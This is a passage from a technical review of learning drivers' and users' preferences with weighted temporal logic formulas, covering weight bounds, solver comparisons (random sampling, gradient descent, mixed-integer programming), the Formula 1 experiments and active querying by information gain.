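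Karagulle and colleagues also give a test for whether a formula can put a given set of trajectories in every order. The test searches for weights under which all the trajectories score exactly 1 and a different condition or moment determines each score. Small changes to the deciding weights can then raise or lower each score separately, so any order is possible. For a robot that must visit certain regions and avoid another, the test failed on twelve similar trajectories. This does not prove that some orders are impossible, because the test is sufficient but not necessary. The same formula passed with 45 trajectories when the trajectories were computer-generated rather than given, but a real robot might not be able to follow them. For driving, the failure on similar trajectories is probably more relevant, since lawful approaches to the same crosswalk often resemble one another.

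### Why weights between 0 and 1 are enough

So far the weights could be any positive numbers, so the search space is unbounded. In the letter, Karagulle and colleagues prove that if any valuation solves the feasibility problem, so does one whose weights are all greater than 0 and at most 1. The learner can therefore ignore weights above 1.

The proof works outwards from the innermost weights. At each "and", "or" or temporal operator, it divides the weights by the largest of them and multiplies the weight one level further out by the same number, so the two changes cancel. The outermost operator has no weight further out to multiply, so dividing its weights by the largest divides every trajectory's score by the same number, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

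The letter illustrates the argument with the formula "eventually, two conditions hold together" and a recording of four moments. The outer weights, on the moments, are (1.5, 0.3, 3, 1.2), and the inner weights, on the two conditions, are (1, 2). The inner weights become (0.5, 1) and the outer ones first (3, 0.6, 6, 2.4), then (0.5, 0.1, 1, 0.4):

| Moment | Margins of the two conditions | Original weights | Inner weights halved, outer weights doubled | Outer weights then divided by 6 |
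|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 1 | 1.5 × min(−1, 2) = −1.5 | 3 × min(−0.5, 1) = −1.5 | 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.3 × min(1, 2) = 0.3 | 0.6 × min(0.5, 1) = 0.3 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 3 × min(2, 2) = 6 | 6 × min(1, 1) = 6 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 3 | 2, 2 | 1.2 × min(2, 4) = 2.4 | 2.4 × min(1, 2) = 2.4 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Score (largest value) | | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Every other trajectory's score is also divided by six, so one that scored 3 now scores 0.5 and still ranks below this one. Because the order of every pair stays the same, the number of correctly ordered pairs doesn't change, and the limit does no harm in the counting version either.

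Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, cite the letter's theorem as proof that the learner can confine the weights to a range from $a_1$ to $a_2$, where $a_1 \geq 0$. The theorem does not cover a lower limit above zero, because such a limit restricts the ratios between weights. If all weights lie between 0.1 and 1, no weight can be more than ten times another. In the four-trajectory example, fitting a user's choice of the first trajectory over the second requires a ratio above 16, so the learner could not fit even this one answer.

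### What makes the search hard

Even inside the bounded region, the best weights are hard to find. The three-answer example has this difficulty with only one unknown weight. As the gap's weight rises from zero, the count starts at 2, drops to 1 at a weight of 0.4, returns to 2 just above 0.5 and drops to 1 again at 2/3. Many optimisation methods follow the slope of the objective uphill, but here the slope is zero between the jumps and undefined at them. The good weights also lie in two separate ranges. Weights of 0.3 and 0.6 both reach the best count, but their average, 0.45, does not. The letter describes the problem as "highly non-convex and non-differentiable".

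Nested minima and maxima add to the difficulty. In the pedestrian rule, an "always" contains an "if ... then", which contains an "until", which takes a maximum over minima. A single condition at a single moment determines the final score, so changing any other weight has no effect until a different value determines the score, and a different weight then controls it.

Weights at different levels also multiply one another. If the weights are known, engineers can translate minima and maxima into linear constraints, using whole-number variables to record which part is the smallest or largest. But when the weights are unknown, the constraints contain products of unknowns, such as a moment's weight times a part's weight. Karagulle and colleagues call these constraints multi-linear and note that they make the problem one of a hard class. Earlier work therefore used random sampling or gradient descent,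 neither of which guarantees the best count.

Finally, there are many weights. On a recording with a hundred moments, the rule "always (gap and speed)" has 102 weights. The pedestrian rule has 306, of which a hundred are for "always", two hundred for "until" and six for the remaining operators. Trying just ten values for each weight of the simpler rule would mean checking $10^{102}$ valuations.

### Many valuations, one ordering

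With hundreds of weights and perhaps fifty answers, many valuations will usually fit the answers equally well. The rescaling argument shows that valuations with different weights can produce the same ranking. In the letter's example, the weight on moment 1 is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.1, depending on how far the rescaling has gone, and all three rank every trajectory identically. The ranking depends on the product of all the weights between each condition and the outermost operator, which the 2026 paper calls a base weight. The ranking determines even these base weights only up to a common factor.

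Valuations that agree on the questions the user answered can still differ on others. After the first two answers in the three-answer example, gap weights of 0.51 and 0.65 fit equally well, but they can disagree about a new pair. Karagulle and colleagues encountered this problem in simulations for their 2024 conference paper, which treats the weights as uncertain and updates their probabilities after each answer. They gave a virtual user known weights and let the learner ask up to twenty questions. When their model assumed the answers were almost free of error, the learner matched nearly all the training answers but performed poorly on the full set of questions. Many valuations fit the same training answers, and the learner had picked one without any basis for preferring it.

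The conference paper describes the size of a weight as hard to interpret, while the 2025 paper claims that each weight is directly interpretable. This difference affects what a carmaker or regulator could learn by reading the weights.

The conference paper is right. Its objection is that the effect of a large weight depends on the operator, and non-uniqueness is a second problem. Non-uniqueness would remain even in the version by Mehdipour and colleagues, where a larger weight always means greater importance. They convert weights to shares, which makes rescaling irrelevant, but a learner could still find many different shares that fit the same answers.

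A weaker version of the 2025 claim can be defended. Rescaling does not change the ratio between two weights on the same operator, and that ratio is meaningful if the margins are in comparable units. To tell which weight is smaller, one would also have to check that the ratio stays on the same side of 1 in every valuation that reaches the best count. After the first two answers above, every fitting valuation puts the gap's weight between 1/2 and 2/3 of the speed's weight, so the gap's weight is smaller. If the ratio could lie anywhere from 0.1 to 10, the data would not settle which weight is smaller.

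In the 2025 paper, Karagulle and colleagues interpret learned weights without such a check. They learned weights for a five-part formula from Formula 1 races at Monza. They first scaled all the measurements to run from 0 to 1, which removes the problem of units. When they left out cars that did not start or finish, they found that starting position mattered most, followed by lap times. When they included those cars, lap times came first and starting position third. The change may be real, since retirements affect what decides a race, but it may also reflect which valuation the solver happened to return.

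### Rankings and demonstrations

The Formula 1 data are finishing orders rather than pairwise comparisons. The 2025 paper extends the method to such rankings, and to demonstrations, by letting the form of the objective depend on the kind of feedback. The objective is a function $f(\phi_w, \mathcal{D})$ of the weighted formula and the data $\mathcal{D}$, which the learner maximises.

The learner converts a ranking into every pair it implies and counts correct pairs as before. A ranking of $P$ trajectories gives $P(P-1)/2$ pairs, so a race with 20 cars gives 190. A ranking can't contain a cycle, which removes one source of contradictions, though the weights may still be unable to reproduce it. Larger errors also break more pairs. Swapping two neighbours breaks one, while moving the winner of a 20-car race to last place breaks 19.

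For demonstrations there is no rejected trajectory. The user supplies $D$ desired trajectories $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_D$, and the learner maximises the sum of their scores:

$$f(\phi_w,\mathcal{D})=\sum_{i=1}^{D} r(\sigma_i,\phi_w)$$

This objective is much less informative than the count. Raising a weight never lowers the score of a lawful trajectory, so if all the demonstrations are lawful, setting every weight to its upper limit is always optimal. The learner can then return equal weights whatever the user demonstrated.

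The paper allows for an extra term, printed as an addition to the objective, that depends on the overall size of the weights. Because the objective is maximised, adding this term would reward large weights, so it must be subtracted to act as a penalty. A small penalty would make the demonstrations affect the weights. For example, if the user demonstrates a gap margin of 3 and a speed margin of 1, the weight on speed stays at its limit of 1, while the weight on the gap falls to 1/3, the lowest value that does not reduce the score. A car that maximised this score would try to keep its gap margin about three times its speed margin, as the user did.

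Unlawful demonstrations cause more trouble than unlawful answers. A demonstration that breaks the gap rule scores below zero, and the learner can bring the score closer to zero by shrinking the gap's weight. If this is the only demonstration, that weight ends up as small as the limits allow. In an "and", however, a tiny weight makes the gap decide the score of nearly every lawful trajectory, so the learner would rank the trajectory with the widest gap first. Soundness still holds, so no unlawful trajectory outscores a lawful one, but a user who demonstrated tailgating would get a car that keeps its distance above all else.

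## Which solver finds good weights: random sampling, gradient descent or exact optimisation?

Because the number of correctly ordered pairs gives a search no slope to follow, the simplest approach is to try weights at random.

### Drawing weights at random

In their 2024 letter, Karagulle and colleagues draw 1,000 weight valuations uniformly, with every weight between 0 and 1. For each valuation, they compute the trajectories' scores and count the correctly ordered pairs, then keep the valuation with the highest count. The answers come from a pilot study in which eight people each judged 50 pairs of simulated trajectories per scenario. The researchers randomly split each person's 50 answers into 35 training pairs for the search and 15 held-out test pairs, and repeated this for ten different splits.

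A thousand draws seems very few for a rule with up to 306 weights. It can be enough because many valuations produce the same ranking. Consider again the rule "$x\ge 0$ and $y\ge 0$" and the four trajectories (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Only the ratio between the two weights affects the ranking:

| Weight on $y$ divided by weight on $x$ | Ranking, best first | Share of uniform draws |
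|---|---|---|
| below 1/16 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.1% |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 9.4% |
| 1/4 to 1 | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 37.5% |
| 1 to 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 37.5% |
| 4 to 16 | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 9.4% |
| above 16 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.1% |

Karagulle and colleagues (2026) list seven rankings for this example, but two of them are impossible because they would need a ratio that is both above and below 1, and the list omits the ranking 3, 2, 4, 1. Removing those two and adding the missing one gives six rankings. A hundred random draws have a 4 per cent chance of missing a given one of the rarest rankings, and a thousand draws will practically never miss it.

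If a share $p$ of the region reaches a certain count, the chance that $N$ draws all miss that share is $(1-p)^N$. A thousand draws therefore have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one valuation from the best 0.3 per cent of the region, however many weights there are. But the best 0.3 per cent may still fall well short of the optimum, and extra weights can widen that gap.

Suppose a rule has one weight for each of a hundred moments, the margins are about equal throughout, and the user cares mainly about the first ten moments. "Always" takes the smallest weighted margin, so a crude version of the user's preference only requires the smallest weight to be among those ten, which happens in one random draw in ten. A more precise version, with all ten early weights below 0.5 and all ninety later ones above it, has a chance of $2^{-100}$ per draw. An extra weight makes good draws rarer if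 it needs a particular value, but not if it has no effect on how the user's trajectories are ranked.

Karagulle and colleagues also want the two scores in a pair to differ by more than 5 per cent of the range between the highest and lowest scores across all trajectories. If the scores run from 0.2 to 4.2, for example, the two must be more than 0.2 apart. Sampling works without this threshold, but they added it because well-separated scores should give gradient descent a better starting point and later produce controllers that reflect the user's preferences more reliably. It also makes up for the fact that the count ignores how large the difference between two scores is. They don't specify whether a valuation that misses the threshold on one pair is rejected entirely or only loses credit for that pair. The first reading would be severe, since a valuation would have to meet the threshold on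 all 35 training pairs.

### Giving the search a slope

Gradient descent starts from one valuation and repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces an error, called the loss. To create a slope, Karagulle and colleagues replace the count with a smooth S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \frac{1}{1+e^{M[r(s_i^+)-r(s_i^-)-\epsilon]}}+\log\left(1+\theta\,e^{\|w\|^2-\|w_{init}\|^2}\right)$$

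The first part approximates the number of wrongly ordered pairs. $M$ is a large number that makes the curve steep, and $\epsilon=0.01$ is a small lead required of the preferred trajectory to discourage ties. If $M$ were 100, a pair would add 0.02 to the loss when the preferred trajectory leads by 0.05, 0.5 when it leads by 0.01, and almost 1 when it trails by 0.05. A larger $M$ brings the curve closer to the true count but also flattens it away from its steep part, so a badly misordered pair has almost no effect on the direction of the search.

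The second part discourages large weights. $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, $\|w_{init}\|^2$ is the same sum at the start, and $\theta$ is 0.01. This part begins at about 0.01. If the sum of squares grows by 5, it rises to 0.9, which adds nearly as much to the loss as one wrongly ordered pair. The researchers describe it as a substitute for the limits on the weights, but it only penalises growth. Soundness also requires every weight to stay above zero. The loss doesn't ensure this, so the software has to do it in some other way.

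They minimised the loss with Adam, a common version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The learning rate was 0.00001, and each step used five randomly chosen training pairs. A run ended when the loss changed by less than 0.000001. They did eleven runs on each split, ten starting from random valuations and one from the unweighted formula. Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so raising a weight from 0.2 to 0.7 takes about 50,000 steps. The learning rate may therefore explain much of the method's slowness.

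### What smoothing does to the guarantee

The minima and maxima inside the score also need smooth replacements. Karagulle and colleagues use the "softmax", an average in which larger values count for more:

$$\widetilde{\max}(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\frac{\sum_i a_i e^{\beta a_i}}{\sum_i e^{\beta a_i}}$$

The smooth maximum is the plain average when $\beta=0$ and approaches the true maximum as $\beta$ grows. The smooth minimum works the same way with the signs reversed. With a small $\beta$, every condition and moment influences the score, so one step can improve many weights at once. With a large $\beta$, as with the exact functions, the search gets almost no information about the weights that don't decide the score.

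However, a small $\beta$ can hide a violation. The unlawful trajectory C from the earlier example has a gap margin of −0.5 and a speed margin of 5. At $\beta=1$ the smooth minimum is about −0.48, which is close to the true value. At $\beta=0.1$ it is about 1.5, so C appears lawful. Karagulle and colleagues therefore warn that lowering $\beta$ may help the search converge but may also compromise soundness. In their experiments they set $\beta$ to $10^{10}$, which makes the smooth functions practically identical to the exact ones. This preserved soundness but gave up nearly all the help smoothing could have given the search.

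A learner needs the smooth score only during training, which makes the trade-off less severe. Once it has found positive weights, it can rank trajectories with the exact minima and maxima, and the proof of soundness then applies in full. However, weights tuned to the smooth score may order some pairs differently under the exact score.

Control engineers face a similar problem when they search for a trajectory that satisfies a formula. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, propose a score that never exceeds the true robustness. They keep the softmax for maxima, since an average cannot exceed the largest value. For minima they use

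$$\widetilde{\min}(a_1,\dots,a_n)=-\frac{1}{k}\log\sum_i e^{-k a_i}$$

which is never above the true minimum and at most $\log(n)/k$ below it. A positive smooth score therefore proves that the trajectory satisfies the formula.

This one-sided guarantee is enough for finding a lawful trajectory but too weak for ranking trajectories. For example, if the rule is "always keep the gap" over a hundred moments and $k=10$, a lawful car with a margin of 0.4 metres at every moment scores about −0.06. An unlawful car that is one centimetre too close at one moment and has wide margins otherwise scores about −0.01, so it ranks above the lawful car. A preference learner that used this score would still need the exact score for its final ranking. Training can use other smooth scores, and Karagulle and colleagues suggest trying them to improve convergence. Many of them can include weights, since Mehdipour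 and colleagues define weighted versions of all the robustness measures then known that build up a score operator by operator.

### Faster tools for computing gradients

Software can compute these slopes automatically. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020) introduced STLCG, a tool that turns any STL formula into a computation graph. The graph records each operation between the measured quantities and the final robustness. Standard machine-learning software can then work backwards through the graph to calculate how a small change in any input would change the robustness. Karagulle and colleagues built a graph of this kind for weighted formulas.

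STLCG goes through a recording one moment at a time, which is slow for long recordings. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) processes all the moments at once. It copies the recording into a table with one column for each starting moment, masks the entries outside the formula's time window, and takes the maximum or minimum of every column together. In tests of six formulas on recordings of up to 512 steps, this cut the median computing time on a graphics processor by 78 to 94 per cent with the PyTorch software library and by 91 to 98 per cent with JAX, another library.

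The new layout also removes a distortion. When STLCG uses the softmax, it applies it repeatedly, each time combining the result so far with the value at one more moment. With very strong smoothing, each step simply averages the two. Over four moments, the one processed last therefore has half the influence and the first two have an eighth each. STLCG works backwards in time, so the end of the recording would count least. Weights learned to show which moments matter to a user could then partly reflect this distortion instead of the user's preferences.

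The speed-up has limits that matter for driving rules. The table grows with the square of the recording's length, or with its cube for "until". On an ordinary processor, the JAX version took about nine times as long as STLCG on an "until" formula, and the pedestrian rule contains an "until" inside an "always". Faster gradients shorten each step but don't reduce the number of steps. Kapoor and colleagues describe a common practice that may help more with that, which is to start with strong smoothing and gradually make the functions more exact. This gives the search a slope early on and an accurate score at the end.

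STLCG++ can also adjust a formula's time windows by gradient descent. A preference learner should not use this feature where the window is part of the law, because changing the window would change which trajectories are lawful.

### How sampling and gradients compared

On the stop-sign data, Karagulle and colleagues found that random sampling and gradient descent reached almost the same average agreement on the training pairs, 81.2 and 80.2 per cent. On the test pairs, sampling reached 77.0 per cent and gradient descent 72.4 per cent. In the pedestrian scenario, sampling reached 91.5 per cent on the training pairs and 91.4 per cent on the test pairs. The researchers skipped gradient descent in this scenario because it converged too slowly on the more complex rule.

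The gradient descent figures are the best of eleven runs per split. If the researchers used the test pairs to choose the best run, 72.4 per cent is too favourable. Still, the difference of 4.6 points is only about two thirds of a pair in each test set of fifteen. It is an average over eight people and over splits that reuse the same fifty answers, so it does not establish that sampling predicts better. The 5 per cent threshold might also have helped sampling find weights that carry over to new pairs, since gradient descent aimed only for a lead of 0.01.

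Sampling's advantage in speed is clearer, although the researchers report no running times. They also started gradient descent from the best sampled weights and saw no significant improvement. This may be because well-separated pairs lie on the flat parts of the logistic curve, where the gradient is small.

Neither random sampling nor gradient descent shows how close its result is to the highest possible number of correctly ordered pairs. If sampling finds weights that order 28 of 35 pairs correctly, the other seven may reflect contradictory answers or preferences that the formula can't express, or better weights might have fitted them. Only a method that finds the optimum, or a limit on it, can rule out the last explanation.

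### Turning products into sums

Solvers for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs) can prove that a solution is optimal. They allow integer variables but only linear constraints, so they cannot handle the products of unknown weights directly. Karagulle and colleagues (2025) remove these products in two steps they call structural pruning and the log-transform.

Their example is the formula "at some moment from 3 to 5, the signal is between 0 and 5", applied to a signal with the values −1, 4 and 2 at those moments:

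| Moment | Value | Margin above 0 | Margin below 5 | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

"Eventually" takes the largest number in the last column, so the robustness is 2. Moment 3 can never determine the weighted score, because any positive weight leaves its value negative while the other two stay positive. Pruning removes it. Let $w_4$ and $w_5$ be the weights of the remaining moments, and $w_a$ and $w_b$ the weights of the lower and upper bounds. The score is then

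$$r=\max\big(w_4\min(4w_a,\,w_b),\;\; w_5\min(2w_a,\,3w_b)\big)$$

This still contains products such as $w_4 w_a$. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so with $v=\log w$ for each weight the score becomes

$$\log r=\max\big(v_4+\min(v_a+\log 4,\,v_b),\;\; v_5+\min(v_a+\log 2,\,v_b+\log 3)\big)$$

The unknowns now appear only in sums. Because the logarithm is increasing, taking it doesn't change which condition gives each minimum or maximum, or which trajectory scores higher. The solver finds the best $v$, and the weights are then $w=e^v$, which are always positive.

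Pruning makes the problem smaller, and it is also necessary because moment 3's negative margin has no logarithm. For a rule-violating trajectory, pruning removes the positive branches instead, so C loses its speed margin of 5 and keeps only its gap margin of −0.5. The method takes the logarithm of 0.5 and reverses the comparison, since a larger violation should mean a lower score. A trajectory with robustness zero needs no calculation, because no weights can change its score. Before these steps, the method must move each "not" inwards until it stands directly before a predicate, where it reverses the inequality.

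Treating each product of weights as a single unknown would also make the constraints linear, but the solver could then return products that no weights produce. In the 2026 paper, Karagulle and colleagues give an example with "always ($x\ge 0$ and $y\ge 0$)" over two moments. The products might come out as 10 for both conditions at the first moment, and 10 and 12.5 at the second, even though this formula requires the ratio between the two products to be the same at every moment. The logarithm avoids this problem because a weight shared by two products becomes a term shared by two sums.

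A MILP typically counts the correctly ordered pairs using one yes-or-no variable per pair, which can be "yes" only if the preferred trajectory scores higher. The solver maximises the number of "yes" values. As it searches, it also calculates an upper bound on that number, and a solution that reaches the bound is optimal.

### Does the penalty on weight size survive?

Karagulle and colleagues prove that pruning and the log-transform do not change the best solution, because the order of the scores stays the same and the count depends only on that order. The proof does not cover the optional penalty $\lambda|w|_p$ on the size of the weights, which they use with $\lambda=0.2$ in their Formula 1 experiment.

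In the new variables, the sum of the weights is $\sum_i e^{v_i}$, which is not linear, so the optimisation problem is not a MILP if it includes the penalty as printed. A solver could approximate the exponential by straight segments, or the software could penalise the size of $v$ instead, which is easy to make linear but has a different effect. A penalty on $w$ pulls all the weights towards zero, and the learner can reduce it without changing the ranking by shrinking every weight by the same factor. Penalising $v$ discourages large ratios between the weights because it pulls them towards 1. This would probably be better at preventing the learner from fitting noise in the data, but the paper does not state which penalty the experiment used.

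The choice also affects what "optimal" means. If the penalty is 0.2 times the sum of the weights, five units of weight carry the same penalty as one wrongly ordered pair. The Formula 1 rule has more than two hundred weights, so the solver may order several pairs wrongly to keep the weights small, and the best penalised solution need not order the most pairs correctly.

Learning from demonstrations has a similar problem, because its objective, the sum of the scores, becomes a sum of exponentials after the log-transform. Replacing that objective with the sum of the logarithms would maximise the product of the scores instead.

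### A robot with five answers

The first experiment in the 2025 paper simulates a robot in a square area. The robot must visit one of two regions within ten seconds and a third region within the next ten, while avoiding a forbidden zone. Karagulle and colleagues generated ten trajectories with random weights and grouped them into five pairs. They made up three sets of answers: an original set, a copy with one answer reversed, and a copy with all five reversed. For each set, they learned weights and computed the trajectory with the highest weighted score.

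The three trajectories differed, and the researchers conclude that the method responds to even small changes in preferences. But reversing one of five answers changes a fifth of the data. Many valuations can also fit five answers equally well, and they may lead to different trajectories. To show that the answers caused the difference, the researchers could have solved the original set from several starting points and checked that the trajectory stayed the same. They don't report such a test, or how many of the five pairs each solution ordered correctly.

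### Four years of races at Monza

The Formula 1 experiment is more informative because it has test data. Karagulle and colleagues learned the weights from the finishing orders of 2021, 2022 and 2024, then used them to predict the 2025 order. They left out 2023, when a false start shortened the race. The formula's five parts cover the laps completed, the starting position, the gap to the car in front, the lap times and the length of pit stops. Its conditions are lenient (for example, lap times must be at most 150 seconds), so they mainly supply margins and weights.

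The solver started from the best of 10,000 random valuations and had a four-hour time limit. For comparison, the researchers ran random sampling 1,000 times with 10,000 draws each. The table shows the percentage of car pairs ranked correctly, with the mean and standard deviation for random sampling. The reduced formula omits the lap times.

| Formula | Cars | Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
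| Full | finishers only | sampling | 86.7 ± 0.6 | 82.5 ± 2.6 |
| Full | finishers only | MILP | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| Full | all | sampling | 81.2 ± 0.8 | 78.8 ± 10.4 |
| Full | all | MILP | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Reduced | finishers only | sampling | 86.7 ± 0.7 | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Reduced | finishers only | MILP | 93.9 | 81.7 |
| Reduced | all | sampling | 81.3 ± 0.8 | 78.9 ± 10.0 |
| Reduced | all | MILP | 90.2 | 64.7 |

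The solver fits the training races better in every case, and more sampling would probably not have closed the gap. If the 1,000 sampling runs for the full formula and finishers only are spread roughly like a bell curve, the best of them reached about 88.6 per cent, well below the solver's 92.9. So with more than two hundred weights, random sampling misses much better valuations. The small variation between runs shows only that they all fell short by about the same amount.

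Better training results did not reliably lead to better predictions. The solver's test result is slightly below the sampling average for finishers and 6.5 points above it when all cars are included. The 6.5-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation between sampling runs. Because the test consists of a single race, the difference also amounts to only about twelve pairs, and one badly misplaced car can put more pairs than that in the wrong order.

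With the reduced formula and all cars, the solver reached 90.2 per cent in training but only 64.7 per cent on the 2025 race, far below sampling's average of 78.9 per cent. Karagulle and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: the weights fitted peculiarities of the earlier races that did not recur. They suggest a stronger penalty or a more representative formula. A thorough search is more prone to overfitting than a crude one because it can find the rare sets of weights that fit chance details of the training races as well as the general pattern.

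The table also suggests that the solver stopped short of the optimum. The full formula can behave like the reduced one if the lap times have such a high weight, relative to the other parts, that they never determine the minimum. This works if every car's lap-time margin is positive and the limits on the weights allow such a weight. The full formula's best training results should then be at least as good as the reduced formula's 93.9 and 90.2 per cent, but the solver reached only 92.9 and 85.3. The penalty and the time limit may each explain part of the shortfall. Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that a solver with a time limit cannot guarantee the optimum, but they don't report the upper bounds, which would have shown how far from it each solution could be.

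### What this means for driving

The 2025 paper contains no test on road-driving preferences, so it is uncertain how well exact optimisation would work on them. Gilpin and colleagues note that the time needed to solve a mixed-integer program can grow exponentially with the number of whole-number variables. Directly encoding "always (gap and speed)" over a hundred moments takes about 300 such variables per trajectory, or 30,000 for the hundred trajectories that one participant saw. By the same count, the three races at Monza need about 32,000 before pruning, and the researchers allowed four hours for that problem. The simplest driving rule therefore gives a problem of about the same size, though with far fewer pairs to order. The pedestrian rule would need more variables because its "until" compares many pairs of moments.

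For a user who has answered a few dozen questions, random sampling is the sensible default. It is fast and, like any method that returns positive weights, it guarantees lawful rankings. No experiment so far shows that fitting more of the training answers makes a learner better at predicting a driver's next answer. Exact optimisation could be more useful to researchers than inside the car. An overnight run on the stop-sign data might show whether any weights could have fitted the 19 per cent of training answers that sampling failed to fit.

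## How many comparisons does a user have to answer?

So far the learners have used fifty comparisons per driving scenario. In their 2024 letter, Karagulle and colleagues say that even fifty "could be overwhelming" for a participant. With the repetition in the stop-sign scenario, each participant made a hundred choices about how a car should approach one sign. A fixed list also wastes questions, because if a user's early answers already show that they like a wide gap, further questions about the gap add little. Active learning means choosing each question based on the answers so far.

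### Questions that are informative but hard to answer

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied active learning to simulated driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their learner starts with all the weights that might describe the user, and each answer makes some of them less plausible. It asks the question expected to remove the largest volume of weights, and it generates the two trajectories itself instead of taking them from a list. It found the user's score faster than learners without these two features.

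Volume removal can favour questions that users can't reliably answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a household robot learning how fast to move. If all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally plausible, the best question by this measure is whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because the answer would remove half the range, but hardly anyone could tell those speeds apart. The measure even gives its top score to a question that shows the same trajectory twice. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal had worked in practice only because the optimiser usually got stuck before it found this useless solution.

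They propose to maximise the expected information gain instead:

$$\text{gain}=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the user will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the user's weights $w$, averaged over the weights that are still plausible, so it measures how hard the user finds the question. A good question is therefore one that the learner can't predict but the user can answer easily. Showing the same trajectory twice gives 1 − 1 = 0, because the user's answer would be a coin toss even if the learner knew $w$.

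Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules with fifteen people on two simulated tasks, one of them driving, and with twelve people on a real robot arm. Each person answered fifteen questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule produced which question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on every task. On the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The groups were small, but the result agrees with the theory.

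### The algorithm, step by step

In their 2024 conference paper, Karagulle and colleagues combine information gain with weighted formulas. They had seventeen rule-satisfying trajectories for each of two scenarios, a pedestrian crossing at a stop sign and an overtaking manoeuvre. Seventeen trajectories make 136 possible pairs. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw $M$ weight valuations at random and compute the weighted robustness of every trajectory under each of them.
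2. Give every valuation the same probability, $1/M$.
3. Rescale the outermost weights so that no two trajectories in a pair have nearly equal scores.
4. Compute the expected information gain of every pair not yet asked, and ask the user about the best one.
5. Update the probability of every valuation by Bayes' rule.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until one valuation has a probability of at least 99 per cent, or the questions reach a set limit or run out. Return the most likely valuation.

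According to the text, the questions stop when any one of three stopping conditions is met. The printed pseudocode joins the conditions for continuing with "or", so it would stop only when all three stopping conditions were met at once.

All the temporal logic is in step 1, which a computer can finish before the user sees the first question. After that, the algorithm only looks up numbers, so a complicated rule doesn't make the user wait between questions.

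The learner interprets the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, using the weighted robustness as the score. Step 3 is necessary because doubling the outermost weights doubles every difference in score without changing the ranking, so the model treats the user as more decisive. Without a common scale, the learner would be biased towards valuations that happen to have large weights. Karagulle and colleagues therefore set an upper limit $u$, between 0 and 0.5, on the probability of the less likely answer to any question. (This $u$ is a probability, unlike the earlier score $u(A)$.) The smallest difference in score must then be at least $\ln\frac{1-u}{u}$, or about 0.58 for $u=0.36$.

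### One update with three valuations

Suppose the rule is again "the gap is at least 2 metres and the speed is under the limit", and the sample holds only three valuations. Their gap weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the speed weight is always 1. The two available questions compare trajectory A (margins of 3 for the gap and 1 for the speed) with B (1.5 and 2), and E (1 and 3) with F (4 and 0.5).

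With a gap weight of 0.3, A scores 0.45 more than B. The smallest difference in the example is 0.1, so multiplying all the scores by 5.75 brings it up to the required 0.58. The difference between A and B becomes 2.59, which gives the answer "A" a probability of 0.93. The other probabilities follow in the same way:

| Weight on the gap | Probability at the start | Chance of picking A over B | Probability after the user picks A | Chance of picking E over F | Probability after the user also picks E |
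|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33% | 0.93 | 55% | 0.24 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 0.64 | 38% | 0.64 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 0.12 | 7% | 0.91 | 14% |

For the pair A and B, the learner's uncertainty is 0.99 bits and the user's average uncertainty is 0.61, so the gain is 0.38 bits. For E and F, the gain is 0.97 − 0.73, or about 0.25 bits. The algorithm therefore presents A and B to the user first.

When the user picks A, Bayes' rule multiplies each valuation's probability by the chance of that answer under that valuation. The three products are a third of 0.93, 0.64 and 0.12. Dividing them by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, gives 55, 38 and 7 per cent. If the user then picks E over F, the middle valuation becomes the most probable, as it should, since it is the only one of the three that ranks both pairs as the user did. But its probability is 55 per cent, far below 99, so the questions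 would continue.

An answer that contradicts a valuation lowers its probability but does not rule it out. For example, the weight of 0.3 is inconsistent with the second answer but still has a probability of 30 per cent.

### What the agreement bound guarantees

The most likely valuation need not be the one that matches the most answers. A valuation that is confident and right about most questions can overtake one that is right about all of them but always hesitant. Karagulle and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two can differ. Over the questions asked, the most likely valuation and the best-matching one must give the same answer to a share of at least

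$$1-\frac{\log(1-u)}{\log u}$$

The proof compares two valuations in the worst case. The first matches all $L$ answers but gives each only the minimum probability, $1-u$, so its likelihood is $(1-u)^L$. The second contradicts $N$ answers. It gives each of those the highest probability the model allows for a contradicted answer, $u$, and gives the rest a probability of nearly 1, so its likelihood is about $u^N$. The second likelihood can match or exceed the first only if $u^N\ge(1-u)^L$, which means that $N$ is at most $L\log(1-u)/\log u$.

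| $u$ | Guaranteed agreement | Disagreements allowed in 12 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 86% | 1 |
| 0.36 | 56% | 5 |
| 0.4 | 44% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 12 |

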